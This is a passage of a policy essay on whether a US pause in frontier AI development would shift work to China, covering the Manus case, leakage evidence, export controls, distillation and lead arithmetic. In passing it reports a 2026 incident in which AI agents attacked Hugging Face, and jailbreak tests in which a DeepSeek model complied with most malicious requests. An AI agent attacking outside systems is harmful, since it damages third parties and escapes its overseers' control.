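Companies can also play governments off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU rules to suit its interests, and that technology companies won over Ireland's privacy regulator. Governments encourage this when they compete for investment. In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues see the order as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to America, which gives other countries more to lose by keeping strict rules.

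Countries could weaken these threats by adopting the same rules, but Lancieri and colleagues think a single global system is unlikely because AI is tied to security and industrial policy. They expect each country to insist on its own rules where it cares most, with some cooperation among allies. A government worried about developers leaving would get much of the benefit of a global treaty from an agreement with the few places they might plausibly move to.

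### Manus and the Chinese response

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. It launched the agent from China in March 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in April. In July the company moved from Beijing to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

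Manus did not move to Singapore to escape safety rules. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that American rules may have prompted the move. Those rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury had reportedly looked into Benchmark's stake in Manus. A Singaporean company could also find it easier to buy advanced chips.

China's government objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. It reportedly barred the two founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, although Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team. Meta did not contest the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). By September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders.

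China then made such moves harder for others. Since July 2026, companies have needed approval to transfer staff abroad in sensitive sectors, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The law firm Freshfields says that moving Chinese technology into an offshore holding company now counts as an overseas investment in itself, so the government can review the move before any sale.

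The Manus case supports Redwood Research's view that a determined government can stop a valuable AI company from leaving. China went further and reversed a deal after the company had moved and been sold. But Manus was much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities. American courts might also restrain a president who tried something similar.

Blocking exits may also lead founders to leave earlier. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew the lesson that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Gordon therefore suggests that Chinese founders may set up abroad from the beginning. Strict exit controls would then lead fewer companies to move and more to start elsewhere, but only the first change would be easy to see.

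### Leakage in carbon pricing and banking

Nobody has measured the leakage rate for frontier AI. Economists have studied leakage for much longer in climate policy, where later measurements have not always matched the forecasts.

The IPCC's 2007 assessment reported that most economic models put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits for richer countries, at about 5–20%. Later studies looked for leakage in company and trade records. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined the emissions of 1,122 companies by region from 2007 to 2014. Of these, 261 fell under the EU's carbon market, which makes polluters hold a permit for each tonne they emit. The study found no sign that those companies had shifted emissions out of Europe.

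In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr found leakage. They estimated the carbon emitted in making traded goods and compared countries with and without binding Kyoto limits. The limits raised the carbon contained in committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones by about 8%. This suggests that some production moved, but it is not a leakage rate, which would divide the extra emissions abroad by the cuts at home.

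The EU's carbon price was low for much of the period that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, and exposed industries received many permits free. As with SB 53, the rule cost companies little, so they had little reason to move. The study therefore does not show that companies would have stayed under an expensive rule. AI development may also move abroad more easily than heavy industry, since a cement maker must ship its product while an AI developer can serve customers from distant data centres. However, an AI developer may need permission to take its most important equipment abroad, which a cement maker does not.

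The British banking evidence gives a leakage rate of about one-third. The regulator changed each bank's capital requirement over time, so Aiyar and colleagues could check whether foreign branches lent more when comparable regulated banks faced higher requirements.

In their companion study of 1998–2007, Aiyar and colleagues also looked for leakage through capital markets, where companies raise money by selling bonds or shares, and found none. The extra credit they found came from other banks. This fits the expectation that a restrained AI developer's closest competitors would take on most of the displaced work.

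The one-third figure is a poor forecast for AI. Foreign branches were already operating in Britain and could expand their lending fairly quickly, whereas a rival developer needs chips, power and skilled staff before it can do more frontier work. That would tend to reduce leakage in AI, at least at first. But a pause forbids some work entirely, while a capital requirement only makes lending more expensive, so a pause leaves more for rivals to take up. Customers can also switch between AI models more easily than a business can find a new lender.

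Bank regulators have since adopted a partial remedy called reciprocity, in which a regulator holds its own banks' foreign branches to the host country's requirement. International banking standards and EU law phased this in from 2014. Countries could do the same for AI by holding their own developers to the rules of any partner country where those developers operate, which would reduce the gain from moving between partner countries. But developers in countries that refused to take part would remain free to expand.

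## Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories close to the frontier, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the two countries. An American law would not bind those laboratories, so they could keep working through an American pause. Their gains would depend on how far behind they are and how well they can do without American models and chips.

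### Who wants what

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause by the United States alone. In September, he proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while checking that they complied. Throughout, he wanted the United States to keep its export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad). In his November essay, he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

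A week later, on 6 December, he was slightly more open to the idea, writing that American developers should pause only as part of a global move that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him calling the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try". He thinks a global slowdown is more realistic. He expects that democracies would tighten security and export controls, which would hold China back, and that the Chinese government would limit its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

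The AI Futures Project would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

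If the United States paused first, China could drag out the talks while its developers caught up. The United States would therefore need to set a deadline, and China would have to believe that American work would restart. If the United States waited for China instead, neither country might pause, since each could cite the other's work as a reason to continue. Pausing first would at least send a more convincing signal than a speech, because the leader would be giving something up.

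Opponents of any slowdown call it a gift to China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. The fear is mostly that the winner would be hostile, rather than careless.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Amodei welcomed this. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

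*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that people must keep control of it. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

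After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over chips. Ng expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

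None of these agreements limits how either country trains AI. Xi's calls for coordination are weak evidence that China would accept a pause, because a country that is behind has reason to want the leading country to slow down. But they count against the assumption that Beijing would refuse to discuss one. On the public record of 2026, the American president has opposed international rules more openly than Xi has.

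### The arithmetic of the lead

A simple formula shows what a pause would cost. It is an illustration, since nobody can measure a lead this exactly. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for P months. Let f be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's new work. During the pause the follower moves at 1 − f of its usual speed, so the lead that remains is

L − (1 − f)P

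A leader that is nine months ahead and pauses for six months keeps a three-month lead if none of the follower's progress depends on the leader (f = 0), and a six-month lead if half of it does (f = 0.5).

The latest published estimates are vague. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and warned that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese developers from evading its chip controls and copying American models. The table uses six months as one reading of "several" and compares it with longer leads.

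| Lead before the pause | After 6 months, f = 0 | After 6 months, f = 0.5 | After 12 months, f = 0 | After 12 months, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 3 months | 6 months behind | None |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months behind | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | None | 6 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Given the current American lead, a full pause of a year would probably let China catch up or take the lead, unless Chinese developers depend heavily on American work. A pause of a few months probably would not.

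A slowdown would reduce the American lead less than a pause of the same length. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while tighter controls held Chinese developers to 70% of theirs, a nine-month lead would shrink to 6.6 months. Amodei hopes for roughly this outcome, although he gives no such figures.

The formula treats every month of progress as equal, which may be wrong now. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A leader that paused would also give up that help. If the follower had a similar boost during the pause, it could close the gap faster than in the table.

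### How much followers copy

Supporters of a pause argue that followers slow down when they have less to copy. The main evidence that Chinese developers copy American work concerns distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done this by collecting answers from American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which the laboratories depend, and a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who called it a shortcut that saves them from building their own sources of training data. Chinese developers also use American models as research tools.

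This suggests that f is above zero, but Anthropic does not estimate its value. The company also says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and have obtained American chips despite the controls. Both would still help them during a pause.

Anthropic cites evidence of distillation to argue for stricter rules against China, but that evidence also weakens the case against pausing. If Chinese developers get much of their progress from distilling American models, they would gain less while American developers paused.

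But the benefit would take time to appear. A follower nine months behind could keep copying models the leader had already released, and would run short of material only as it caught up. Suppose copying supplies half of the follower's speed when the gap is nine months, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap. After a six-month pause, the lead would be about 3.9 months, compared with 6 if copying had stopped when the pause began. If the pause continued, the follower would catch up after about twelve and a half months. The leader could keep more of its lead by blocking distillation of its existing models during the pause, but it would have to detect the accounts doing it.

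### The chip supply

A follower also needs compute to overtake the leader. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies in the United States and friendly countries. Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory the chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. China cannot buy those machines and, according to Anthropic, cannot yet make the memory in large quantities.

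The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. It still bans the most advanced ones, but in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip, case by case (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Few H200s reached China at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but that both governments were still scrutinising the trade. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to late October. By November it had stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026), and it did not explain why.

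The controls leak mainly because smugglers take chips into China and Chinese companies rent access to chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was possible because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

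On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to block China's indirect access to American AI chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). It is too soon to know whether the rule works. It relies on data centres and exporters to find out who really owns their customers, and some of them have a financial reason not to check carefully.

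China has cheap and abundant energy, but its own chips do not yet make up its shortfall in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans that puts the computing power of chips made by the Chinese company Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

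Chinese developers still use American chips for training. According to US government and media reports cited by Anthropic, one of them, DeepSeek, used banned American chips for its latest model as of May 2026. But developers also need compute to answer users' questions, and each Huawei chip used for this can free an American one for training.

Chinese developers are short of chips, and they cannot take over American work without the compute to do it. If American companies paused and bought fewer chips, export controls would stop most of the surplus from going to China. The leakage rate would then be low, even though the American lead would shrink. The political danger is that a chipmaker whose American customers had paused would have more reason to lobby for permission to sell to China. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 there.

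### Whether the controls backfire

One objection to export controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. Anthropic replies that China's main chip industry programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own.

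This reply is only partly convincing. The controls could still have sped up a programme that began before them, since Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. However, China would probably pursue its own chips anyway, and the low deliveries of licensed H200s in July, when Beijing was also scrutinising purchases, fit that view. If the dangerous period comes within a few years, as both Anthropic and the AI Futures Project expect, controls that work for five years and then fail would still have served most of their purpose, though they would be a poor basis for a pause lasting decades.

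Another objection is that the controls make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief that the competition is zero-sum because whoever first builds something like human-level AI will use it to dominate. If the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, it has little reason to trust an American proposal to pause AI development. The controls have also caused friction. ABC News reported that Trump suggested the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

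Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This has some logic, since a country that expects to fall further behind may welcome an agreement that freezes the gap, while one that expects to overtake has a reason to delay. The events of 2026 don't clearly support either view. The leaders agreed on an incident channel while the controls were in force, and on human involvement in military decisions days after the Commerce Department tightened them. But neither agreement required China to give up much, so they are little evidence of whether it would accept a pause.

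Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it would gain if its rivals had fewer chips and could not copy its work. It has also given up some business for its position. According to Chhabra, it has refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China. Many of its figures come from other people's reports, and its choice of which to cite favours controls, though its commercial interest does not make the figures wrong.

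### Are Chinese developers less careful?

The displacement argument holds only if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Most of the evidence suggests they are, at least about misuse.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic, which reports these results, also cites an outside assessment that found Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused far fewer requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than American models did. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for such weapons.

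Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. This makes misuse harder to prevent, although Anthropic says Chinese developers are starting to withhold the weights of their best models.

Independent ratings suggest that the less careful developers are not all Chinese. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than the other five companies. Three of those five were Chinese (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud), but two were American (xAI and Meta). If work moved from Anthropic to xAI, the loss of care might be as large as if it moved to China.

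Some Chinese institutions have published plans for managing severe AI risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework that sets limits for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Like the American companies' frameworks, it is voluntary.

China has also had binding rules for longer than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules are largely about content, including political content, and they exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

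Evidence about loss of control shows less clearly that Chinese developers pose the greater risk. The best-known incident of 2026, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's systems, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A longer list of American incidents may partly reflect fuller disclosure, but it also shows that leading developers face dangers that followers have not yet had to manage.

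Refusal tests don't measure the risk ratio in the break-even condition, because a model that complies twelve times as often is not necessarily twelve times as dangerous. If Chinese developers are twice as risky overall, an American pause would raise total risk only if more than half the work it stopped moved to them. China's chip shortage makes that unlikely in the near term. The stronger worry is that China would reach dangerous capabilities first.

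### How long the safety work would take

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about how much time researchers need. Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, whereas today's models give researchers plenty to study.

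Lifland does not expect researchers to become confident within a year or two that they can align AI far beyond human ability, even with AI speeding up their work. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development. He reads Amodei as implying that the United States could achieve this by slowing down largely on its own, but disagrees because he thinks the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

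Both estimates are judgements, and no experiment has yet shown how long alignment research will take. If Amodei is right, the lead Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 would roughly cover the time needed, but the present lead of several months would not, which is why he puts so much weight on export controls. If Lifland is right, even a two-year lead would run out before the work was finished, and the United States would need an agreement with China to get the remaining time.
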